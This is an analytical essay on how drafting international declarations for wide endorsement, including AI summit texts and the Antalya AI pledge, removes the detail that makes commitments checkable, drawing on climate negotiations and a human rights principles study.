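# Do Broad Consensus Texts Make International AI Commitments Harder to Verify?

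## Consensus texts and what it takes to check a commitment

International declarations on artificial intelligence are joint statements in which governments, and sometimes companies, set out principles for AI and promise to act on them. The host usually wants as many signatories as possible, so it looks for wording that all, or nearly all, of the invited parties can accept. A declaration, pledge or treaty worded this way is a consensus text. Its commitments are the sentences in which a named party promises to do something.

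Some commitments are much easier to check than others. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". It is hard to think of a government action that would clearly break this commitment. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the ETO AGORA collection of AI policy documents, a group of AI companies committed to publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in ...". When that summit opened, anyone could check which companies had done so.

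Comparing the New Delhi and Seoul clauses does not show whether the search for wide acceptance removes the kind of detail that makes the Seoul clause checkable, because the two differ in almost everything else as well. The New Delhi clause has 89 endorsers, nearly all of them governments. The Seoul clause began with 16 companies, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and its subject is much narrower.

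### How a consensus text comes about

Consensus means that nobody objects, which is weaker than everybody agreeing. *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* (Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues, 2024), a handbook for delegates to the UN climate talks, places it somewhere between a majority and unanimity. The chair judges whether consensus exists, and any party may challenge the ruling. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as a delegation's oral or written statement to the meeting that it objects to a proposal.

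The effect of a single objection depends on the forum. In the UN General Assembly, one request for a vote ends consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. In the climate talks, a decision can pass over the objection of one or a very few parties. Delegations that let a text pass may still put reservations on record. Roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions now pass without a vote. The UN's reason is that the Assembly can only recommend, and governments that did not vote for a recommendation are less likely to carry it out. That sounds plausible, though the UN offers no figures for it. The argument also concerns only willingness to act, so it leaves open whether anyone could tell afterwards which governments had acted.

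Governments spent several months in New York negotiating the resolution that set terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*). The second revised draft, posted in June (United Nations, 2025), tasked the Panel with issuing "scientific assessments" amounting to one summary report a year. By the fourth, dated 17 July, these had become "evidence-based scientific assessments". The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August (UN General Assembly, 2025). The final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (United Nations, 2025), keeps the annual report. So at least one countable duty survived a negotiation open to all 193 member states, though it falls on the Panel and not on any of the governments that agreed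 to it.

Governments joined the New Delhi declaration differently. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the date in the declaration's preamble, the Council of the EU's secretariat (2026) sent member states' delegations a revised draft in which the number of countries was blank and the list of endorsers held only the placeholders A, B and C. Apart from those gaps, the adopted text differs from the draft in little more than spelling and grammar. A government that disliked the wording at that stage did not need to object in a meeting, because it could stay off the list.

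Published counts of the endorsers differ slightly, which suggests that some joined late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 endorsers, including the United States and China, for a declaration that appeared a day later than expected. The embassy's copy lists 89, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The Seoul list also grew. The UK government (2024) added organisations to its page for the commitments in an update of 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* counts twenty. Those who joined either text late may have had no hand in the wording they accepted.

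### Declarations and treaties

A treaty is an agreement by which states intend to create legal rights and duties between themselves. A state usually has to both sign and ratify a treaty to be bound by it. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament. A political declaration creates no legal duties of its own. Whether a text is a treaty or a declaration depends on what the participants intend, and its title is a poor guide to that.

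The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, has been trying to describe the line between binding and non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reported on behalf of its drafting committee that an express statement of non-binding status is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The committee chose "normally" because other provisions in the same document, such as a clause on settling disputes, may contradict the statement. Some members wanted the statement to create a presumption, and others resisted. Where a document has no such statement, lawyers have to weigh its features as a whole.

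The New Delhi declaration calls various frameworks and guidelines it mentions "voluntary and non-binding" but does not state its own status. There is little doubt that it is non-binding too, because its endorsers mostly "recognize" and "take note of" things, and there is nothing to ratify.

A commitment's legal force does not determine how easily it can be checked. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but Duvic-Paoli and colleagues point to an article in it under which the parties "share a long-term vision" on technology, and which prescribes no course of action. The Seoul commitments are voluntary but contain a deadline. A treaty can also contain both vague and checkable clauses. Under the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, each party must address the risks of private companies' AI in a manner conforming with the convention's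 "object and purpose", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. But in the text that the Council of the EU (2024) circulated, each party must also submit a declaration to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, when it signs or ratifies, on how it intends to carry out that duty, and it is easy to check whether a party has done so.

### Measurable, measured, kept, useful

People who ask whether a declaration works may be asking any of four questions. Is a commitment measurable, meaning that an outsider could say in advance what would count as keeping it? Has anyone measured it by publishing an assessment of what the parties did? Did the parties keep it? Did keeping it do any good?

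The UN Panel's annual report illustrates all four. One report a year is measurable. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, reported that the Panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A news item is a minimal measurement, but it is enough to establish that the Panel produced something within a year of the resolution. It is open to argument whether a preliminary report satisfies a duty to issue an annual summary. It is much harder to tell whether any government has made a better decision because of the report, and the resolution's wording does not help answer that.

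Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) make a similar separation in *The Concept of Legalization*. They define how law-like an agreement is by the features of its rules and leave out compliance, because otherwise nobody could ask whether law-like rules improve compliance. A footnote gives an example of a precise rule having less effect than a vague one. If drivers on a road normally do 50 miles per hour, a sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40. A speed limit of 55 would be easy to check and everyone would obey it, but it would not change how they drive.

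The question of whether broad drafting makes commitments harder to verify mainly concerns the first two of the four, being measurable and being measured. Verification is a stricter kind of measurement because it requires evidence that the assessed party does not control. An AI company's own account of how well it follows its safety framework would not qualify.

### The six-question test

To check a commitment, an outsider needs to know who must act, what they must do, how much of it and by when, whom they report to, and who judges the result. These details are the commitment's checkable content. The two opening clauses compare as follows.

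| Question | New Delhi clause | Seoul clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "We", all the endorsers together | Each company on the list |
| What act? | Advancing shared aspirations | Publishing a safety framework |
| How much? | No amount | One framework, covering severe risks |
| By when? | No date | The AI summit in France, held in February 2025 |
| Reported to whom? | Nobody | The public, since the act is itself publication |
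| Judged by whom? | Nobody | Nobody |

The New Delhi clause only partly answers the first question, "who", and does not answer the rest. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues note that a provision addressed to "each party" puts a duty on every state individually, whereas one addressed to all parties may create only a collective duty. If 89 endorsers together fail to advance an aspiration, it is hard to say which of them fell short.

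The Seoul clause does well until the last row, but it lets an outsider check only that a document exists. In the same sentence, the companies undertake to develop and deploy their most advanced AI "responsibly", with no test for whether they have. The commitments set out in numbered paragraphs what the companies' approaches should cover, so a patient reader could judge whether a given framework is thin, but nobody is assigned to do so.

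A commitment can also answer one of the questions and still require little. The UN Panel must update the General Assembly on its work "up to" twice a year. Because that number is a maximum, a Panel that gave one update, or arguably none, would not be in breach. Hedges, phrases that let a party do less without breaking the text, have a similar effect. Under the Paris Agreement, each party "shall, as appropriate" engage in planning for adaptation to climate change, and the party itself decides what is appropriate.

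### Obligation, precision and delegation

Well before there were AI summits, Abbott and colleagues described international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it, or make further rules.

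Each dimension is a scale, and in principle each can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. In practice the dimensions are slightly related. According to the US State Department's manual, undertakings in very general terms, with no criteria for performance, often reflect an intention not to be bound, so vague wording can be a clue to weak obligation.

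The six questions fit this scheme fairly well. The questions of what act, how much and by when break precision into parts. The New Delhi clause belongs at the bottom of the scheme's precision scale, among rules under which it is impossible to determine whether conduct complies. The questions about reporting and judging fall under delegation, though reporting fits loosely, because a company that simply publishes a document has not delegated authority to anyone. The question of who must act touches on obligation, since a duty needs somebody to bear it. Legal force is deliberately left out of the six questions because an outsider can check a voluntary promise as easily as a binding one.

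Delegation can make up for missing precision. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but courts and agencies have defined it case by case, and a firm can find out whether it has complied. A clause without specific amounts and dates may therefore still be checkable if a court or similar body can interpret it. Most areas of international relations have no such body. Abbott and colleagues observe that the governments bound by a vague norm usually end up interpreting it themselves, and for that reason treat precision as especially important between states.

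### Why vague and precise clauses cannot simply be compared

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether broad drafting makes commitments harder to check. Successive drafts of one text can show whether dates, numbers and reporting duties drop out as more governments join. Later assessments can reveal which clauses anyone measured. Comparing clauses within a single text holds the parties and the year constant. It also helps to follow one subject as its rules become more specific, as with the ozone layer, where a binding but general convention in 1985 led two years later to the much more precise Montreal Protocol.

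A difference in how often vague and precise clauses are later measured or found to have been kept cannot simply be credited to the wording, because negotiators do not use vague wording at random. Linos and Pegram (2016) note in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* that states often reserve flexible language for controversial provisions. Abbott and colleagues likewise regard imprecision as generally a deliberate choice and seldom as bad drafting.

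Suppose a group of governments agrees to hold a yearly meeting on AI and, very reluctantly, to limit some military use of it. The text sets a date for the meeting but qualifies the limit with "as appropriate". Five years later, the meetings have all taken place and nobody can say whether the governments kept to the limit. The wording may have contributed to this difference, but the governments were always going to hold the meetings and might have evaded the limit however firmly they had phrased it. A simple comparison of the two commitments would attribute the whole difference to wording and so exaggerate its effect.

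The Seoul clause may be a similar case. In announcing it, the UK government said leading developers would publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so". Any company that already had one could accept the deadline without changing anything, so the clause is poor evidence that deadlines change behaviour.

It is hard to tell whether a commitment goes unmeasured because of its wording or its subject. Subjects that are easy to count attract both numbers in the text and assessors afterwards, while those that are hard to observe from outside, as much of AI development is, might have gone unmeasured under any wording. Separating the two effects requires a text whose vague and firm passages did not result from bargaining over difficult subjects. Linos and Pegram found something close to that in a 1991 set of principles on national human rights institutions, which governments had almost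 no opportunity to dilute.

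## How drafting for wide endorsement changes a text

Unlike the 1991 principles, most international texts go through rounds of negotiation in which governments can weaken them. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described the usual result in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. When everyone must agree, the parties can adopt only the measures that the least enthusiastic party will accept. Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

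Each government compares the draft with having no agreement. A government that is comfortable without one can reject anything that asks for more than it wants to give, and the others know this. They would prefer a stronger text, but they settle for a weak one because it gives them more than a failed negotiation would. This holds only as long as the keener governments cannot pay the reluctant one, put pressure on it or go ahead without it. In the UN climate talks, where a lone objection need not block a decision, the text presumably moves towards the position of the most reluctant party that the chair does not dare overrule.

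### Breadth against depth

If a text has to be acceptable to its most reluctant party, adding an even more reluctant one weakens it for everyone. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth (how many parties endorse a text) and depth (how much they would have to change to follow it).

In an invented example, five states, A to E, are negotiating a common duty. They will accept at most 50, 40, 30, 20 and 5 units of effort respectively.

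| Members | Highest duty they all accept | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | 5 | 25 |
| A to D | 20 | 80 |
| A to C | 30 | 90 |
| A and B | 40 | 80 |
| A alone | 50 | 50 |

Admitting E adds 5 units but loses 60, because A, B, C and D each drop from 20 to 5. The group of three delivers the most units, even though it leaves out two willing states.

Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, replied in 2004 that the trade-off depends on every state taking on the same duty. If each state can commit to its own maximum, the total is 145, and E's membership adds 5 units without reducing what the others commit to. Economists tend to agree. Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, review the research on environmental agreements and report that it is generally more efficient to give countries different duties when their costs of acting differ.

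Negotiators often choose uniform duties anyway. According to Kassab and Zaki, uniform duties can seem fairer, are simpler to negotiate when governments do not know each other's costs, and give everyone a common reference point. Different duties also make it obvious which countries bear more of the burden. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for the United States and other industrialised countries but not for China, and the United States never ratified it. In the invented example, A would have to accept ten times E's duty, and A's parliament might well ask why. A would also have a good reason to pretend that its maximum was 30.

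The example treats all five states as equally important, which is rarely true. Suppose that E emits twenty times as much as each of the others, and that a unit of effort counts in proportion to the emissions of the state making it. A common duty of 5 then yields 20 units from A to D together and 100 from E, for a total of 120, compared with 90 from the group of three. The broad agreement achieves more whenever E emits more than fourteen times as much as each of the others. The same goes for a duty on companies that train the most advanced AI models. If most of those companies were in E, an agreement without E would cover very little, and some of the companies in the other four states might move to E.

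### Lower ambition and lower checkability

The duty of 5 units is weak, but an inspector could check it as easily as a duty of 50. If the five states had instead promised to "maximise their efforts", the duty would sound more demanding than any number, but nobody could check it. Underdal's law predicts small numbers, but it does not explain very well why texts leave numbers out.

One reason they disappear is that some disputes have no midpoint. Jan Klabbers, an international lawyer, titled a lecture course on treaties *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* (2025), a phrase he borrowed from the legal scholar Philip Allott. It means that a treaty mostly records what the parties still disagree about, in a form that all of them can sign. Klabbers also draws on a distinction between disagreements over interests, where the sides can often compromise, and disagreements over values, where they usually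 can't. For drafting, this suggests that governments arguing about how much to cut can settle on a lower figure, while those arguing about whether to cut at all have to leave the question out or find a phrase that each side can read in its own way.

Another reason is that clear wording makes it easier to catch a government that falls short, as Kassab and Zaki point out, and leaves the government less room to respond to surprises. So a state that fully intends to make 20 units of effort may still refuse to sign for 20 because others could hold it to that number.

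Drafts from COP31, the UN climate summit held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, lost both kinds of content. According to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*, one draft kept a promise of money for adapting to climate change but dropped the figure of US$120 billion. This made the promise harder to check without openly reducing it. Euronews' *Fossil fuels scrubbed from COP31 draft deal despite growing momentum* (2026) reported that by 19 November the draft no longer mentioned fossil fuels. Das (2026), in *COP31*, found that a later draft still included an ambition to raise electricity's share of global final energy consumption to 35 per cent, but no explicit commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The electricity figure is exact, but no particular country has to act on it.

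The deletions did not bring agreement either. The talks ended without a deal on the proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

### Drafting moves that remove checkable content

Negotiators have fairly few ways to make a sentence easier to accept, and each tends to remove a particular detail that an outsider would need to verify the commitment.

| Move | Example | What becomes hard to establish |
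|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Dropping the US$120 billion from the adaptation promise | How much |
| Weaker verb | "Consider implementing" for "implement" | What act |
| Hedge | A date for "those Parties ready to do so" | Whether the duty applied to a given party |
| Examples in place of duties | "For example by", followed by a list | Which act the parties promised |
| Menu of options | "One or more of the commitments below" | Which act, until a party chooses |
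| Collective "we" | A joint goal of US$100 billion a year | Who fell short |
| Undefined term | "Unabated" coal power | What counts |
| Disclaimer of obligation | "Create no new obligations" | Whether there was a promise to break |

The same passage can contain both a checkable detail and wording that cancels it. In 2013 the climate conference invited countries to submit their planned contributions by the first quarter of 2015, but only "those Parties ready to do so". Duvic-Paoli and colleagues point out that each party decides for itself whether it is ready, so no party could miss the date. Developed countries' goal of mobilising US$100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 had a number and a deadline, but it set no share for each country and counted money from "a wide variety of sources". An assessor could try to say whether the group had reached the total, but if it had not, each country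 could blame the others.

Changing "shall" to "should" turns a required act into a recommended one, while changing "implement" to "consider implementing" replaces the act itself. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues explain that a party told to "consider" something must reflect on it but need not act, and outsiders cannot observe reflection. "Promote" and "facilitate" cause a similar problem, since almost any activity can pass as promotion.

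A disclaimer probably does the least damage of the eight, because it leaves any act, amount or date in place and mainly limits what a critic can call the result. Negotiators can also move a sentence into the preamble, the introductory part of a text. According to Duvic-Paoli and colleagues, parties may use the preamble to include wording that someone wants without creating a binding commitment.

### Two late changes at climate summits

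Two of the best-known edits in climate diplomacy took place on the last day of a summit, and they affected checkability in different ways.

Under Article 4.4 of the final draft of the Paris Agreement, in December 2015, developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries "should" continue enhancing their own efforts. American lawyers objected to "shall" because a binding duty to have such a target could have forced the Obama administration to ask a hostile Senate for consent. A UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

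The edit made the sentence less binding but no less precise. Developed countries now "should continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", and anyone can check whether a country's target covers the whole economy and sets an absolute cut. A critic can still say that a government has not done what the article recommends, but not that it has broken a duty. Evidence on compliance would be needed to tell whether firmer verbs make governments behave differently.

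The edit at the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021 removed more. The draft decision called on countries to accelerate efforts towards "the phase-out of unabated coal power". In the closing session, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, proposed "phase down" instead. Switzerland and the Marshall Islands were among those that complained, but, in an example of Underdal's mechanism, they let the change through because blocking it would have put the whole package at risk.

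Replacing "phase-out" with "phase-down" removed the only quantity in the phrase, an endpoint of zero. A country that closed one power station could claim to have started a phase-down. But the original wording was already hard to check. It set no date, so nobody could have said in any given year that a country was late. The decision did not define "unabated", which roughly means without equipment to capture the emissions, and countries undertook only to accelerate efforts "towards" the goal. The edit therefore seems to have lowered the ambition a good deal but made the commitment only a little harder to check.

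### The Antalya AI pledge, line by line

The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the presidency of the COP31 summit, invites governments, companies, cities, universities and others to use AI for climate action and to limit AI's environmental footprint. The presidency released it in October 2026 and launched it on 16 November with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The pledge contains most of the eight drafting moves.

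| Wording | Drafting moves | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: the objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive, create no new obligations" | Disclaimer | Nothing; it sets the status of everything below |
| Lead-in to the four actions: "taking into account our national circumstances and capabilities" | Hedge, collective "our" | Nothing; each signatory judges its own circumstances |
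| Action 1: power and build AI infrastructure "sustainably, for example by" increasing the share of clean energy | Undefined term, examples | Very little; the share has no baseline, and a signatory may prefer another example |
| Action 1, further on: "appropriately allocating infrastructure costs" | Undefined term, examples | Nothing; a signatory could defend almost any allocation |
| Action 2: "Design, manage or procure AI responsibly" | Undefined term, menu ("or"), examples | A little; a footnote names technical standards, but using recognised standards is only an example |
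| Action 3: "Support assessment and reporting" of AI's environmental impacts | Weaker verb, examples | Whether a signatory gave some kind of support; none has to report |
| Action 4: "Strengthen financial support" for AI in climate action | Examples, no amount | Whether support rose, if somebody records the starting point |
| Closing part: "inviting signatories to take stock of collective progress" at each climate conference until 2030 | Weaker verb, collective subject | Whether a stocktake took place each year |
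| Annex for governments: "begin compiling and publicly reporting" an inventory of the digital sector's energy use and emissions | Menu, hedge | Whether a government that ticked the box published an inventory |

The main text contains only one percentage, and it describes the problem. Electricity use by AI data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. The preamble recognises the importance of measurement and reporting, but the examples given in the commitments, under action 3, are promoting cooperation to build the capacity needed for assessment and "facilitating" the sharing of results in accordance with national circumstances. A signatory could do both for years without anyone learning how much electricity its data centres use.

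The stocktake is more concrete, with a venue, a first date (COP32, the next summit) and a final year. But the text only invites signatories to take part, and they would review collective progress, so a signatory that had done nothing could attend every session without being singled out. The ITU's launch announcement went further. It described signatories as committing to "measurable actions" and promised annual tracking of progress until 2030, "ensuring accountability and momentum" (ITU, 2026). The pledge itself does not require signatories to submit anything that anyone could track.

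*Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), a statement by the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, suggests what firmer wording would look like. WRI's chief data officer, Evan Tachovsky, welcomed the pledge's direction but found that it lacked accountability mechanisms. Among other things, he wanted AI companies to be required to disclose their energy and water use and to pay for their own grid upgrades. The pledge refers to "appropriately allocating" grid costs, whereas an outsider could check Tachovsky's requirement by looking at who paid for the upgrades.

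The annex recovers some of what the main text gives up, because signatories tick boxes next to additional commitments, which turns a promise by "we" into a promise by a particular country, such as Kenya. Each party takes on what it is willing to do, which resembles Gilligan's case of differing duties. The inventory option is the easiest government commitment to check, because anyone can see whether a government has published one. But it has no deadline, and the annex's introduction refers to indicating "our interest and priorities" rather than promising anything.

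About 80 endorsements had come in by the morning of the launch, with 271 specific commitments, an average of three to four each. Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, gave these figures, as quoted in the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). He did not say how many of the endorsements came from governments. The "specific commitments" are presumably ticked boxes. If so, their number is a poor guide to how much the signatories will do. The list was still open after the summit, according to ITU's *Green Digital Action* page.

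No signatory had a veto over the Antalya pledge. A host that invites signatures to a finished text can go ahead without reluctant parties, as the hosts of the New Delhi declaration could have, so Underdal's law does not apply directly. The pressure toward vague wording comes from the host's wish for a long list of signatories, and perhaps from a wish to avoid embarrassment later. In Kassab and Zaki's model of treaty-making, the moderator loses prestige when members visibly fall short of a precise text. If the text is completely vague, any behaviour can pass as compliance and the moderator loses nothing. A host who cared mainly about prestige would therefore write vaguely even if every invited party were willing to accept something firmer. We cannot tell from the pledge's final wording which of these motives was at work.

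### Does vagueness buy signatures?

Hosts who draft for wide endorsement assume that vague texts attract more parties than precise ones. Kassab and Zaki tested this for environmental agreements, and according to their abstract, vagueness reduces countries' incentives to ratify. If that were right, hosts would lose their usual reason for making a declaration less specific.

Their model explains how it could be right. Each country chooses how much effort to put into reducing pollution. Countries differ in institutional capacity, meaning how much reduction they get from a given effort, and each knows only its own. Negotiators choose how precise the text will be, on a scale *a* from 0 to 1. A government that joins then settles on an effort somewhere between what it would do alone and what would be best for the whole group:

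effort = (1 − γ) × effort alone + γ × cooperative effort − γ × capacity, where γ = *ar* / (1 + *ar*)

Here *r* is how much the government cares about its international reputation compared with its voters. The cooperative effort grows with the number of members, because each member's effort benefits all the others.

In an invented example with *r* set to 1, a country of average capacity (zero in the formula) would make 1 unit of effort alone and belongs to a group of ten for which the cooperative effort is 10. Under a completely vague text, γ is 0 and the country makes 1 unit of effort, as if it had never joined. It makes 4 units at half precision and 5.5 at full precision, which is only halfway from its effort alone to the cooperative level. To get closer, its government would have to care far more about its reputation.

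Precision therefore makes joining more demanding. It also makes joining more worthwhile, because each new member raises the standard for all the others, but this matters only if the others will act on it. Countries in this model will do more when more of them take part, whereas my five invented states had fixed limits. The model predicts that a more precise text will attract more ratifications if most countries have high capacity, and fewer if capacity is spread evenly.

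The prediction is fragile for negotiations among mostly low-capacity countries. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab 2020), an earlier conference version of the paper, concluded that precision would raise participation among these countries. The later version, written with Zaki, concluded that precision would lower it. The two versions share the same basic set-up, so modest changes in the analysis seem to be enough to reverse the prediction for a large part of the world.

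Kassab and Zaki studied ratifications between 1980 and 2018 of five agreements: the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They scored each text from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including numerical targets, reporting and review, and sanctions. Montreal and Kyoto each scored 10 out of 12, Paris scored 5, and the other two scored 4 each. In regressions that control for fixed differences between countries and between years, they found a negative relationship between vagueness and ratification for all five agreements, strongest for Paris and Kyoto.

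The way they measure vagueness makes this result close to meaningless. They multiply each agreement's score by one for a country that has ratified and by zero for a country that has not. A country's score therefore changes when it ratifies, so the regression partly compares ratification with itself. Taken literally, the multiplication should produce a positive relationship, since only ratifiers can score above zero. The negative relationship they found would follow automatically if they multiplied the precision scores and then converted them to vagueness, because every non-ratifier would look maximally vague. One version, covering ratification of any of the five agreements, accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the variation in the data, which is implausibly high for a study of government behaviour.

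Another weakness of the sample is that the great majority of states had ratified all five agreements by 2018, so the data provide some evidence about which states joined sooner but very little about which stayed out. Kassab and Zaki also report that vagueness is associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions among countries that ratify. The estimate is small, and it is smaller still and not statistically significant in a version of the analysis with about twice as many observations.

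Studies with many more treaties, which Kassab and Zaki summarise, suggest the opposite. A 2013 study by Thomas Bernauer and colleagues compared 211 global environmental treaties and found that those with more precise obligations had fewer ratifications. A 2016 study by Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi followed the choices of 160 countries on 220 agreements between 1950 and 2000. It classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features (quantitative targets, monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes), and found that fewer countries joined hard treaties. Kassab and Zaki object, with some justification, that both studies treat a treaty's design as given, when negotiators choose it with the likely members in mind. A precise treaty may have few members because only a few countries cared about the subject. Still, these studies do not build the outcome into the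 measure, and I would give them much more weight.

Bernauer and colleagues also found that precise obligations deterred ratification but clear provisions on monitoring and enforcement did not. If the same holds for AI declarations, a host who cuts the reporting clause to attract more endorsers makes the commitments harder to verify without gaining any endorsers. But the researchers suggest that monitoring provisions in environmental treaties mostly exist on paper, and that governments may sign them readily because they don't expect anyone to use them.

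## What firm verbs and dates do to compliance scores

The wording of a text can affect what a government does after accepting it. The best evidence comes from *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram's study of the Paris Principles, the 1991 standards for national human rights institutions. These institutions are independent public bodies, such as commissions or ombudsman offices, that investigate abuses and advise on legislation.

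### A text that governments did not negotiate

The Principles came out of a three-day UN workshop in Paris. Few people expected it to produce a document, so many governments stayed away. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, mostly from human rights institutions, non-governmental organisations and UN agencies. They spent the first two days describing how their institutions worked, while four of them, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes. The workshop adopted it unanimously on the last day, without debate. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged and without a vote, and observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

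Under the Principles, an institution "shall" have some features and "may" have others. The drafters ran out of time before reaching several more. Which wording a feature got was largely accidental. For example, hardly anyone at the workshop knew how Latin America's human rights ombudsmen worked, so powers typical of those offices tended to be listed under "may" or left out.

Linos and Pegram picked 22 features that affect an institution's independence and power. Eight have firm wording in the Principles (such as a legal basis in the constitution or a statute), nine have flexible wording (such as hearing individual complaints or publishing an annual report), and five do not appear (such as protecting officials from dismissal without cause). Law students then read the charters of institutions in 107 countries and recorded which features each had at its founding. Another legal scholar independently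 sorted the features by wording and agreed with Linos and Pegram on 21 of the 22.

The drafters apparently did not reserve firm wording for the easiest features, which would have made the comparison misleading. Institutions founded before the workshop already had, on average, 63 per cent of the features that later received firm wording and 64 per cent of those that received flexible wording. The 36 experts surveyed rated the two groups as equally hard to put in place. They rated the firm features as somewhat more important (4.5 against 4.0 on a five-point scale), so some governments may have adopted those on their merits. But the experts answered in about 2013, after the Principles had had two decades to shape opinion, and adjusting for their ratings barely changes the results.

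### What the new institutions adopted

Among institutions founded after the workshop, a feature had a 55 per cent chance of adoption if the Principles left it out and a 74 per cent chance if they included it with firm wording. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving the feature out.

Some countries set up strong institutions whatever the UN recommends. Linos and Pegram allowed for this with country fixed effects, which give each of 71 countries its own baseline, so the estimate comes from comparing features within the same institution. With this adjustment, firm wording multiplied the odds of adoption by about three, and flexible wording did not change them. A feature with a 50 per cent chance of adoption when the Principles left it out would have had a roughly 76 per cent chance with firm wording.

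They also compared institutions founded before and after the workshop. This comparison is less reliable because the two groups are in different countries, although those countries were similar in wealth, democracy and respect for human rights.

| Wording and type of state | Chance of adoption before the workshop | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, all states | 65% | 78% |
| Flexible, all states | 65% | 58% |
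| Firm, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Flexible, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Firm, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 64 to 44 per cent counts against the view that a weak clause is always better than none. Linos and Pegram suggest that a government that wants to look respectable but fears a powerful watchdog puts its effort into the features critics can hold it to and does less on the rest. The data do not quite establish that flexible wording did harm, though, because features that the Principles leave out also became rarer in authoritarian states, by an amount that could be chance. The safest reading is that flexible wording such as "may" did no better than leaving a feature out.

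The study is also weaker than its large number of observations suggests, because wording varies only between 22 features and the margins of error allow for repeated observations of a country but not of a feature. The features came in packages. The drafters knew the commission model best and the UN went on to promote it, so governments that copied other countries' commissions would have picked up many of the firm features whatever verbs the text used. Linos and Pegram partly answer this by examining the features one at a time, and they find that almost every firm feature with room to spread did spread, while almost none of the others did.

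Chile's experience suggests that the verbs themselves mattered. Handling individual complaints is the main task of most national institutions in Latin America, but Chile's institute, founded in 2009, cannot receive them. Antonio Viera-Gallo, a minister, defended the omission by arguing that under the Principles this power was "not indispensable". The UN's human rights representative for the region objected that Chile's would be the only national institution in Latin America without it, and Chilean campaigners ended up arguing against a strict reading of a UN standard. Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, found complaint-handling particularly useful because it helps institutions build broad support.

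The flexible clause left critics unable to call Chile's conduct a breach, but it did not make that conduct harder to observe, because anyone can read Chile's statute and see that the institute takes no complaints. A network of the institutions themselves gave an "A" to those with all the features set out in firm language. Linos and Pegram suspect that this is partly why those features spread, although the grade brought little beyond status and speaking rights in some UN bodies. Firm verbs might achieve less in a declaration that nobody grades.

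Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on International Principles for Anticorruption Agencies* (2015) took the result as a warning for people who want similar principles for anti-corruption agencies. Linos and Pegram themselves, on the political science site Good Authority, thought that governments might concentrate on the Paris Agreement's firm clauses on emissions and neglect its flexible ones on adaptation. Both are extrapolations from one unusual text. Firm wording may also narrow uptake, since Linos and Pegram found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China would have set up institutions sooner under looser wording.

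### How researchers score summit promises

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto grade a much larger set of promises. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies plus the EU, and the G20 adds large emerging economies. Their leaders issue long communiqués every year, which the research groups check on their own initiative. The G7 group has published yearly compliance reports since 1996, and the G20 group since 2008.

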